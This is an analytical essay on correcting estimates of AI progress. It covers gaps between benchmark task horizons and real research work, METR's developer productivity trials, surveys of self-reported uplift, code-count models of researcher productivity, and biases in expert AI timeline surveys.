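Google's ratio of 41 is comparable with OpenAI's only if Google treats tasks, time and help the same way. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, with humans still involved even where parts of the work were becoming automated. That is consistent with a short internal horizon, but it concerns the speed of research, so it can't confirm a figure of 9 minutes. For now, OpenAI's data are the better basis for a discount.

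### Objections to the comparison

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections. The first is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure, which has merit because of the conversion problem. The second is that Anthropic may be far ahead. This would not explain the gap at OpenAI, because the ratio of 33 compares OpenAI's models with their own work. It could mean the gap is smaller at Anthropic, but Naam points out that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

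METR's and Naam's findings could both be correct, even though they seem to conflict, because they measure different things. METR estimated the speed of a research programme and found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Thezvi sees no clear bottleneck to further acceleration and thinks AI could largely take over its own development in 2027. Naam estimated the length of task an agent can do reliably. An agent that often needs help with tasks longer than a quarter of an hour can still speed up a researcher who runs several agents at once, as more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were doing by mid-October. A forecaster should use the finding that matches what they are forecasting.

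The third objection is that researchers may give agents some tasks that nobody could do as described, so even a better model would fail them. We can estimate how much this matters by dividing OpenAI's success rates by the share of tasks that are possible and redrawing the curve.

| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3 hours | 26 minutes |
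| 20% | 4 hours 8 minutes | 44 minutes |

If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be 2.7 times as long. This large correction would remove only about 1.4 of the five doublings in the gap. The gap would disappear only if there were several errors of this size, all in the same direction.

### A constant gap or a widening one

Naam claims, based on OpenAI's figures for June to October, that the gap is widening. If he is right, benchmarks also give the wrong growth rate. One plausible reason is that abilities may improve at different rates. Second Thoughts suggests this by comparing AI with manufactured goods, whose costs fall at different rates as production grows.

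OpenAI's figures support Naam at 80% success but barely at 50%. In March, the success rate was 23% on the shorter tasks and 13% on the longer ones. The table shows the horizons we get by drawing curves through the two groups' success rates in March and October.

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

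If test horizons doubled every four months, the gap at 50% success would have grown only 1.3-fold over the seven months, well within the error of such data. At 80% success it would have grown 2.6-fold. Benchmark progress does not seem to have slowed at OpenAI. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's public estimate of 14.

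The slow growth at 80% is weak evidence, because it depends on the exact slope of the curve. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16. The worse result gives a longer horizon because it makes the curve steeper, which raises the estimated success rate on short tasks. The 50% horizon would have changed by only about 8 minutes. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing success rates for tasks of 10 to 30 minutes, where the 80% horizon seems to lie.

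Forecasts depend heavily on which of these growth rates we choose. Suppose OpenAI's agents had an 80% horizon of 12 minutes in October 2026, and we want to know when the horizon will reach an 8-hour working day.

| Gap between tests and work | Internal horizon doubles every | Reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4 months | Mid-2028 |
| Widening slowly | 5 months | Around the end of 2028 |
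| Widening fast | 19 months | Early 2035 |

A change in the mix of tasks could also look like a change in ability. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 72% of technical questions but only 29% of tasks that involved building training and evaluation environments. In a hypothetical case, researchers use agents only to monitor training runs, with 79% success, and to write code to serve models, with 25%. If monitoring's share of the tasks rises from a fifth to a half, overall success rises from 36% to 52% even if the agents are no better at either.

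OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of its reported gains. Its September report described notable growth in technical help and monitoring, which would raise the average success rate. It also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would lower the average, so the direction of the bias is unclear. OpenAI could remove much of this bias by calculating a success rate for each kind of task and averaging those rates with the same weights every month. Even then, researchers might delegate harder problems of each kind as their trust grows.

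A better test of Naam's claim would run old and new models on the same set of real tasks, including tasks they fail. METR would also have to test the same models directly, to avoid converting ECI values. If the ratio between a model's horizon on real tasks and its horizon on METR's tests stays the same from older to newer models, the gap is constant.

A forecaster may have to work for years without knowing whether the gap is constant or widening slowly. If each estimate of the gap is typically off by one doubling, two estimates have to differ by about 2.8 doublings before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gap would take a little over a year to widen that much at the fast rate in the table above, and more than four years at the slow rate.

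### When the work speeds up but the output doesn't

Completing a task is only part of producing a finished product. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

The increase in coding activity shows that the tools could do, or help with, a lot of programming. The much smaller increase in releases suggests that something else limited them, such as review, testing or decisions about what to build. Suppose coding had been about 36% of the work behind each release. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, releases would rise by 30%. An ordinary bottleneck could explain the result even if the AI-written code were as good as the rest. Poor code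 that needs a lot of repair could also explain it, and the two percentages alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. The 180% is also an upper figure, so the typical difference between activity and releases may be smaller.

The 30% is a poor measure of what models can do. If the bottleneck is a weekly meeting, better models would not raise the figure much, while a change in how the firm works could raise it even with the same models. But the 30% is more relevant than any horizon for forecasting how many new products AI will help bring to market.

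### Choosing a discount

There is no single discount for all tests and all work. A forecaster can choose one in four steps.

1. **Match the task type.** Use field data on the kind of work in the forecast. At OpenAI, the odds of success were 11 times as high for monitoring training runs as for writing serving code. If both kinds of task were equally long, the October curve would turn this into a 39-fold difference in horizon, slightly more than Naam's whole gap. A discount based on the average would be far too large for monitoring and far too small for serving code.

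2. **Match the success rate.** METR's 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 is for 50% success. Dividing it by OpenAI's 80% horizon of 12 minutes gives a ratio of 60, but about a factor of 10 comes from the different success rates. The treatment of human help has to match too. For a forecast of what researchers achieve with agents, aided successes should count, while for a forecast of unattended work they should not.

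3. **Match the date and the model.** Compare field results with test results for the models that people were using at the time. If only the month is known, adjust for the lag, at half a doubling for every two months on the usual trend. Comparing September's best model with the work of older ones quadrupled Naam's ratio.

4. **Carry a range forward.** Use a low and a high ratio, and repeat the forecast with a constant and a widening gap.

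Suppose a test trend with a four-month doubling time reaches 8 hours at 80% success in January 2027, and the target is research work like OpenAI's. If the test horizon stays 6 to 33 times as long as the horizon on real work, agents reach 8 hours of real work between November 2027 and September 2028. If the gap is that size in October 2026 but the real-work horizon doubles only every five months from then on, the range becomes March 2028 to March 2029. The fast-widening case would push the date into the 2030s. That case deserves some weight, but less than the others until there are success rates on short tasks to support it.

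## Correcting self-reported productivity and counts of output

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises the output of a person or a research programme. An agent's success rate doesn't measure it, so companies and researchers ask workers how much AI helps them, or count what the workers produce. Both methods usually overstate uplift.

### What developers believed and how long they took

The clearest evidence that people misjudge how much AI raises their productivity comes from a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers listed their tasks before METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. If METR had just counted finished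 tasks, developers with AI could have looked more productive by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, but AI increased it by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. Outside experts in economics had predicted savings of 39%, and outside experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

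The developers estimated that they took 20% less time, but the measurements showed 19% more. In terms of speed, they thought they were 1.25 times as fast when they were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Given the uncertainty in the measured slowdown alone, this factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.7.

We can't simply subtract this error from answers given in 2026, partly because it isn't clear whether to treat it as a ratio or a difference. Suppose somebody reports working three times as fast, which means taking 67% less time. Dividing by the factor of 1.5 gives a corrected speedup of 2. Subtracting the gap of 39 percentage points instead reduces the time saved to 28%, which is a speedup of 1.4. The subtraction could never give a speedup above 2.6, even for somebody whose work had become instantaneous.

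Circumstances have also changed since the trial. Developers mostly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and only 44% had used Cursor before. They knew their projects very well, and those projects had strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues warn that their result may not hold in other settings or for later models. By 2026 many developers had more practice with AI and ran several agents at once, and we don't know whether this made their self-assessments better or worse. The trial shows that developers can be wrong even about whether AI helps them, but it doesn't provide a correction factor for 2026.

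### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these results:

| | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval | Implied speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
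| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because some developers declined to take part rather than do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

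Holding back a few tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose the new developers held back a quarter of their work, on which AI would have saved 80% of the time, and AI saved 4% on the rest. Across all their work, the saving would have been 23%. This assumes that the developers were right about which tasks AI would speed up, and the first trial gives us some reason to doubt that. The measured speed-up is therefore probably a lower bound.

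This bias also grows over time. As models improve, developers become less willing to work without them, so trials of this kind underestimate the benefit more. Measured uplift could level off while actual uplift is still rising.

Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, which made the measurements less reliable. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks for which METR did not allow AI, and one finished none of them. If they mostly gave up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI was too short, which again hid some of AI's benefit.

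One way to avoid the selection problem is to compare two AI models instead of AI with no AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

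Everyone in the pilot could use AI, and they could not choose an easier task. But the pilot covered only one task, which had an easily measured goal. It also measured uplift relative to Opus 4.6, so to get the total uplift from Fable 5 we would have to multiply the result by the uplift from Opus 4.6, which the pilot did not measure. People also usually find the easiest improvements first, so the last few hours of work may add little, and a small lead in quality can then look like a large saving in time.

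### Speed and value

Even an accurate self-report of speedup can overstate how much more valuable someone's work has become, because AI changes which tasks people do as well as how long they take. METR (2026) therefore distinguishes uplift on old tasks (those people would do without AI), uplift on new tasks (those they choose once they have AI), and uplift in value.

METR illustrates this with an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. The value of the day's work is √(documents × pull requests). Suppose a document always takes one hour, and AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one.

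- Without AI, the engineer writes 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests. With AI, this work takes 4.8 hours instead of 8, so the uplift on old tasks is 1.67.
- With AI, the engineer writes 4 documents and 4 pull requests. Without it, this work would take 24 hours instead of 8, so the uplift on new tasks is 3.
- The value rises from √3.2 to √16, so the uplift in value is 2.24.

When people allocate their time well, the uplift in value lies between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new tasks. Uplift on old tasks is too low because it ignores the benefit of doing more of the work that AI speeds up. Uplift on new tasks is too high because it counts all the time the extra work would have taken without AI, even though nobody would have spent that time on it.

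METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI lets them do it with little effort. A possible example comes from Anthropic, where Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that greatly reduced one kind of software error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably not have paid somebody to spend four years on them, so they were worth less than four years of an engineer's ordinary work.

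Estimates based on records of AI use have the same problem. METR (2026) analysed the transcripts of seven of its technical staff and found that AI cut the time they spent on tasks they used it for by factors of 1.5 to 13. It treats these figures as a soft upper bound on uplift, because people use AI most where it helps most. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long the pull requests of 41 contributors to OpenAI's Codex would have taken without AI. The estimate for a single day's work exceeded 24 hours on 8% of the days contributors worked in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI also calls its estimates an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

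### What surveys of uplift can show

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. This gap roughly matches the engineer example, where a threefold uplift on new tasks means a 2.24-fold uplift in value. METR had expected a larger gap.

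The value figures may still be too high. METR mostly recruited online and by email, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. If enthusiasts were more likely to respond, the median is too high for technical workers in general. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. But they may also have overreacted to it, or their work may be different.

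METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public output from two and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It had doubts about two more, and too little information to judge another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as greater speed or quantity than greater value. The median is therefore a better summary of such a survey than the mean, which a few extreme answers can raise a lot.

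METR removed only 3% of respondents for contradictory or impossible answers, but the remaining answers could still be too high, because someone who overestimates their uplift can do so consistently. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but METR considers this weak support for the reported uplift, partly because the employer, rather than the worker, gets most of the benefit.

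Surveys may be more useful for measuring change. Respondents put their uplift in value at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. If they overestimate by the same factor every year, true uplift rose about 1.5-fold from 2025 to 2026. But all three figures came from a single survey, so the one for 2025 depends on people's memory of how useful AI was a year earlier. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would at least show whether their forecasts match their later answers.

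Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains. An earlier Anthropic survey found that staff reported a 50% productivity boost and that 27% of the work Claude assisted with would not otherwise have been done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. By October, informal polls gave a figure of 12 times, which METR considered very weak evidence.

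The March question was about the kinds of projects staff would have worked on anyway, so accurate answers should measure uplift on old tasks and give a lower bound on uplift in value. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about their new tasks instead, which would make the answers too high. Anthropic expects the true uplift in March was somewhat below four.

METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity, who may be less biased than the workers.

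### A survey that may have made AI look weaker

Surveys about AI can also err in the other direction. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey asking whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic concluded that none of the participants thought so. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objected to the survey on several grounds.

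Only 16 people took part, and five of them (31%) initially did not choose the lowest answer. The 95% confidence interval for the share of similar staff who would answer this way is 11% to 59%.

More participants would not have made the answers more precise, though. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a participant who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was practically zero. Even a thousand such answers would not have established that the risk was very low. METR suggests adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

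The wording may also have pushed people towards the lowest answer. Anthropic told participants that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling a dangerous level of capability in or out, and the heading above the key question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic then followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk. METR found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it saw, but this kind of follow-up can only shift the result towards less risk. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a "no".

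METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any important field of research. This example shows why a forecaster should read a survey's original questions before correcting its results. Dividing the results of every staff survey by a standard factor for overconfidence would have made this one less accurate.

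### From lines of code to researcher uplift

Counting output avoids asking people to imagine work without AI. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day into the company's codebase as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the actual gain.

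He used a production function, which is a formula for how much somebody produces from given inputs. In the simplest version, known as Cobb-Douglas, research output is

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

where C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code increases by a factor of M and other work stays the same, the researcher uplift is

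U = M^β

Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding. With eight times as much code, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

The Cobb-Douglas formula fixes how easily code can replace other work, and we don't know whether it gets this right. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is close to zero, extra code is nearly useless without more of the other work. When it is high, code can take the place of most other work. Cobb-Douglas corresponds to σ = 1. For other values, Kwa used

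U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

where g is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding. For example, if σ = 2 and β = ½, the equations become U = (g + 1)/2 and 8 = g²/U. Solving them gives g = 4.8 and U = 2.9. Kwa's results for several values of σ are:

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
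| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The estimated uplift hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work, because we already know how much code people produced. If code is a poor substitute, people use the time they save to do more of the other work, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding enormously faster. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. The uplift is about the same in both cases because the extra code is less useful when the speed-up is larger.

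This works so well only because 8 happens to be close to e² (about 7.4), where σ has little effect on the estimated uplift. If staff had merged 20 times as much code, values of σ from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from 3.4 to 6.0. Forecasters who apply the method to another count will have to check again how much the result depends on σ.

The share of time spent coding matters much more. With eight times as much code, the uplift is 1.9 if coding took up 30% of researchers' time and 4.3 if it took up 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

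The eightfold increase is also an average, and the increase may vary widely between people. If half the staff merged 15 times as much code as before and the other half merged the same amount, the average increase would still be eightfold. But their average uplift would be 2.4 instead of 2.8, because each extra line adds less value for people who already produce a lot.

### Allowing for wordy and low-value code

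The estimate of 2.8 counts every new line as equal to an old one, but AI can make code longer without making it do more. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their code was about 1.83 times as long when they could use it, with a wide 95% interval of 1.22 to 2.57. AI slowed developers down in that trial, yet measured by lines per hour, they would have appeared about one and a half times as productive with it.

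If AI inflates Anthropic's code by the same factor, the real increase is about 4.4 times (8/1.83), and the simple formula gives an uplift of 2.1. Kwa also allowed for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. This correction alone lowers the estimate from 2.8 to between 2.3 and 2.7. Together with the correction for length, it lowers the estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1.

The correction for length is uncertain because it comes from a few developers using much older models. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the recent growth. Output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. If AI-written code did not get much wordier in that time, wordiness inflated all three figures but explains little of the rise between them.

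Low-value code could distort both the count of output and the estimate of uplift. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR build tools they would never have written by hand, such as an interactive map of how a project's tasks depend on one another. If staff write more such code every quarter, the count grows faster than useful output does. The uplift would also be lower than the formula implies if staff write code because they enjoy using AI, since the formula assumes that they divide their time to get the most research done.

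Nate Rush, one of several people at METR who disagree with Kwa, thinks these problems could be large. He suggests AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it might have very little value. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of about 1.6. More generally, he objects to changing one's mind so much because of a single metric.

Some corrections raise the estimate instead. The calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also made researchers 1.3 times as fast at everything else, Kwa's original estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. His own central estimate is 2.5, and he thinks an uplift below 2 is unlikely. Given how little we know about the value of the extra code, a range of about 1.5 to 3 seems more reasonable.

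We can also check the self-reports against the code count. In the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's research staff reported a fourfold uplift, the company merged 5.8 times as much code per person. The simple formula converts this to an uplift of 2.4, or 1.8 after correcting for length. The self-reported uplift was about 1.7 to 2.2 times the code-based estimates. The two are not strictly comparable, because the poll covered only research staff and the code-based estimates leave out any help with other work.

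### From researchers to the pace of research

If researchers become 2.8 times as productive, research does not become 2.8 times as fast. AI research also depends on compute, which researchers need for experiments and training runs. Kwa uses a formula suggested by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of research = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With compute held constant, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. The table shows how the corrections to the code count change the estimated speed of research. The last row assumes, for illustration, that half of the remaining code is worthless.

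| | Increase in useful code | Researcher uplift | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Corrected for length | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Corrected for length and worthless code | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Doubling the pace of research under this formula requires a productivity uplift of about 3.5. Anthropic's April 2026 statement that AI's effect on its progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling is therefore compatible with Kwa's estimate that its researchers were more than twice as productive.

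Errors in the count have a small effect on the final result. We raise the count to the power of 0.5 and then 0.55, so overestimating useful code by a factor of two makes the estimated pace only 21% too high. The exponents matter more. Eight times as much code makes research 1.4 times as fast if coding took up 30% of researchers' time before AI, and 2.2 times as fast if it took up 70%. Better data on how researchers spent their time would therefore help more than a slightly better count of code.

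The weight of 0.55 is uncertain, and the formula assumes that labour can replace compute fairly easily. If the elasticity of substitution between them were 0.5 instead of 1, an uplift of 2.83 would speed up research by a factor of 1.55. Even infinitely fast researchers could then speed it up by a factor of only 2.2, because they would still have to wait for their experiments.

### Steps for other counts of activity

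The same approach works for other counts, such as papers written, experiments run or customer requests handled.

1. Check who and what the count includes. Anthropic divides its lines of code by everyone who contributed in the past twelve months. If salespeople started writing a little code, the average would fall even though no engineer had become less productive.

2. Correct for changes in the unit. Compare the same tasks done with and without AI, and divide by the difference in length or number. If AI leads people to split one paper into two, for example, halve the count.

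3. Discount work that nobody would have done before. Ask somebody who doesn't benefit from a high count to judge the value of a random sample. It helps to compare the count with a final product as well, such as the software releases in the study that MIT Sloan described.

4. Estimate how much of people's time the activity took up before AI, and raise the corrected count to that power. Try several shares, and check how much the result depends on the elasticity of substitution.

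5. Include AI's effect on the rest of the work. Leaving it out gives an uplift that is too low if AI helps there as well, and too high if people now spend hours checking what AI has produced.

6. Convert the result into the target quantity. For the pace of AI research, this means allowing for compute. For a company's sales, it might mean allowing for the number of customers.

7. Calculate the result with low and high values for every uncertain step, and compare the range with evidence that doesn't depend on the count. A trial with a fixed task is a good choice, because participants can't raise their measured uplift by doing more low-value work.

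## Correcting expert surveys and forecasts by their record

METR timed its developers and showed that they had misjudged their own speed. We can't yet check an expert's forecast of human-level AI in 2050 against the outcome, but we can find out who answered a survey, compare the answers to differently worded questions, and check the same people's forecasts on questions whose outcomes we now know.

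### Who answers

In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues invited all 2,652 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences to take a survey, which they reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). About 20% responded, and 296 people (11%) gave usable forecasts. Their pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

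Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying response bias, although non-respondents had published more influential work and were less likely to be at universities. Their comparison covered only traits visible from outside, though, and people who expect AI soon may also be more eager to answer. If 50% of respondents but only 35% of non-respondents expected a milestone by 2060, and 11% of people answered, the true share would be 0.11 × 50 + 0.89 × 35, or about 37%. The survey's figure would be about 13 points too high, nearly the full 15-point gap between the two groups, because so few people answered.

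The pooled date also depends on the mix of respondents. Those who took their first degree in Asia gave waiting times 49% shorter than those who took it in North America. If the Asian group makes up a larger share of the next survey, the pooled date will move earlier even if nobody has changed their mind. Anyone comparing two surveys should therefore reweight them to the same mix, or compare only people who answered both.

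### How the question is worded

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 survey, it asked some respondents about tasks and others about occupations, and the forecasts for machines outperforming humans at every task and for the full automation of labour were decades apart. Using AI Impacts' method, Adamczewski (2024) estimates a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2110 in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*.

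Slow adoption by businesses can't explain this gap, because the occupation question was only about when machines could be built to do every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Most of the gap must be error, but we can't tell from the survey which group was closer to the truth. Perhaps the word "occupation" reminds people of duties they forget when they think about tasks.

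AI Impacts also asked half of the respondents for the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance within a fixed number of years. For tasks, the median respondent in the first group put the 50% point at 20 years. In the second group, the median chance was 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40, so the change of wording doubled the waiting time. Zhang and colleagues found an effect of similar size, with waiting times 57% shorter when they fixed the probabilities rather than the years.

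Adamczewski pools all the versions into one distribution, with a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This is reasonable when two questions are about nearly the same thing and we don't know which wording is better. But 2073 is a compromise between inconsistent answers, so it should come with a wide range. It also depends on Adamczewski's use of the median instead of the mean, a choice he has very low confidence in. He recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates instead of a single year. He also finds that the task result got far more coverage than the occupation result, so somebody who knows the survey only from the news has probably seen the earlier date.

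### Forecasting what a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). It asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that a scenario of "rapid" progress best matched reality. The average expert answered 23%. In its report, FRI first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress, but now describes it as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose that scenario. Readers welcomed the correction in the comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*.

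The difference matters because some panelists may choose "rapid" even if progress is slower, and some may not choose it if progress is rapid. Let p be the probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that would then choose "rapid", and b the share that would choose it anyway. The expected share is pa + (1 − p)b, so

p = (share − b)/(a − b)

An expert who answers 23% gives rapid progress a probability of only 4% if they expect a to be 90% and b to be 20%, but 28% if they expect a to be 70% and b to be 5%. The formula also assumes that people answered the question FRI asked, and at least one superforecaster has admitted to misreading it.

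People are also poor at predicting their peers' answers. In the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), AI experts guessed their own group's median probability that digital minds would exist by 2040. Their average guess was 32%, but the group's actual median was 50%.

It makes sense for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) to ask such questions, because it can score the answers later, but a forecaster has to read them literally. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in spring 2026 gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. The unconditional chance by 2050 is therefore only about 40% (80% of 50%). It reaches 50% around 2057, if we interpolate between the conditional 50% date of 2050 and the conditional 75% date of 2065.

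A sincere forecast that AI will do well on a test can also imply little about AI's ability. FRI reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028, two years before the median expert's date. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many of the same people thought an early win would mean little. The human score dates from 2024, many questions concern data-rich subjects such as weather and sport, and there are so many AI entries that one might win by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in this reading, but the caveats come from FRI's full report.

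### The record depends on the source and the question

The oldest useful record comes from a tournament that the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined the 69 questions with known outcomes. The forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, while those of computing power and the number of research papers were too high. Prieto found no bias across all the questions together, so someone who checked only the overall record would have left both errors uncorrected.

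This record is old, since most of the outcomes came before or just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some of the computing questions were also about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, so errors on those questions are weak evidence about the computing power available for AI.

Experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the average probability they gave to four AI achievements that later happened, which was 24.6% for experts and 9.7% for superforecasters. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't just pessimistic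 about technology in general.

This kind of bias can shrink as forecasters learn. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which machine-learning researchers became better calibrated about benchmark performance by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate it. A correction estimated from the first year would have been too large for the researchers' second-year forecasts.

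By 2025 some forecasters had largely stopped underestimating progress on benchmarks. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly followers of its posts and newsletter, to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes. The last column of the table compares odds for percentages and plain values for other quantities.

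| Question | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.8 times too low |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 2.8 times too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.7 times too high |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 1.9 times too low |
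| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 3.2 times too high |

Two of these errors need a closer look before anyone blames the forecasters. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had lowered SWE-bench Verified scores, but OpenAI's later audit implies a ceiling of about 84% for a model with no prior knowledge of the benchmark. The forecasters may have judged the models' ability correctly but failed to account for the faulty tasks.

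The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date. Epoch AI puts the true rate at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have raised it from $6.4 billion to at most $19.2 billion. The old figure explains some of the error, but revenue also grew by a factor of about 4.8, much faster than they expected.

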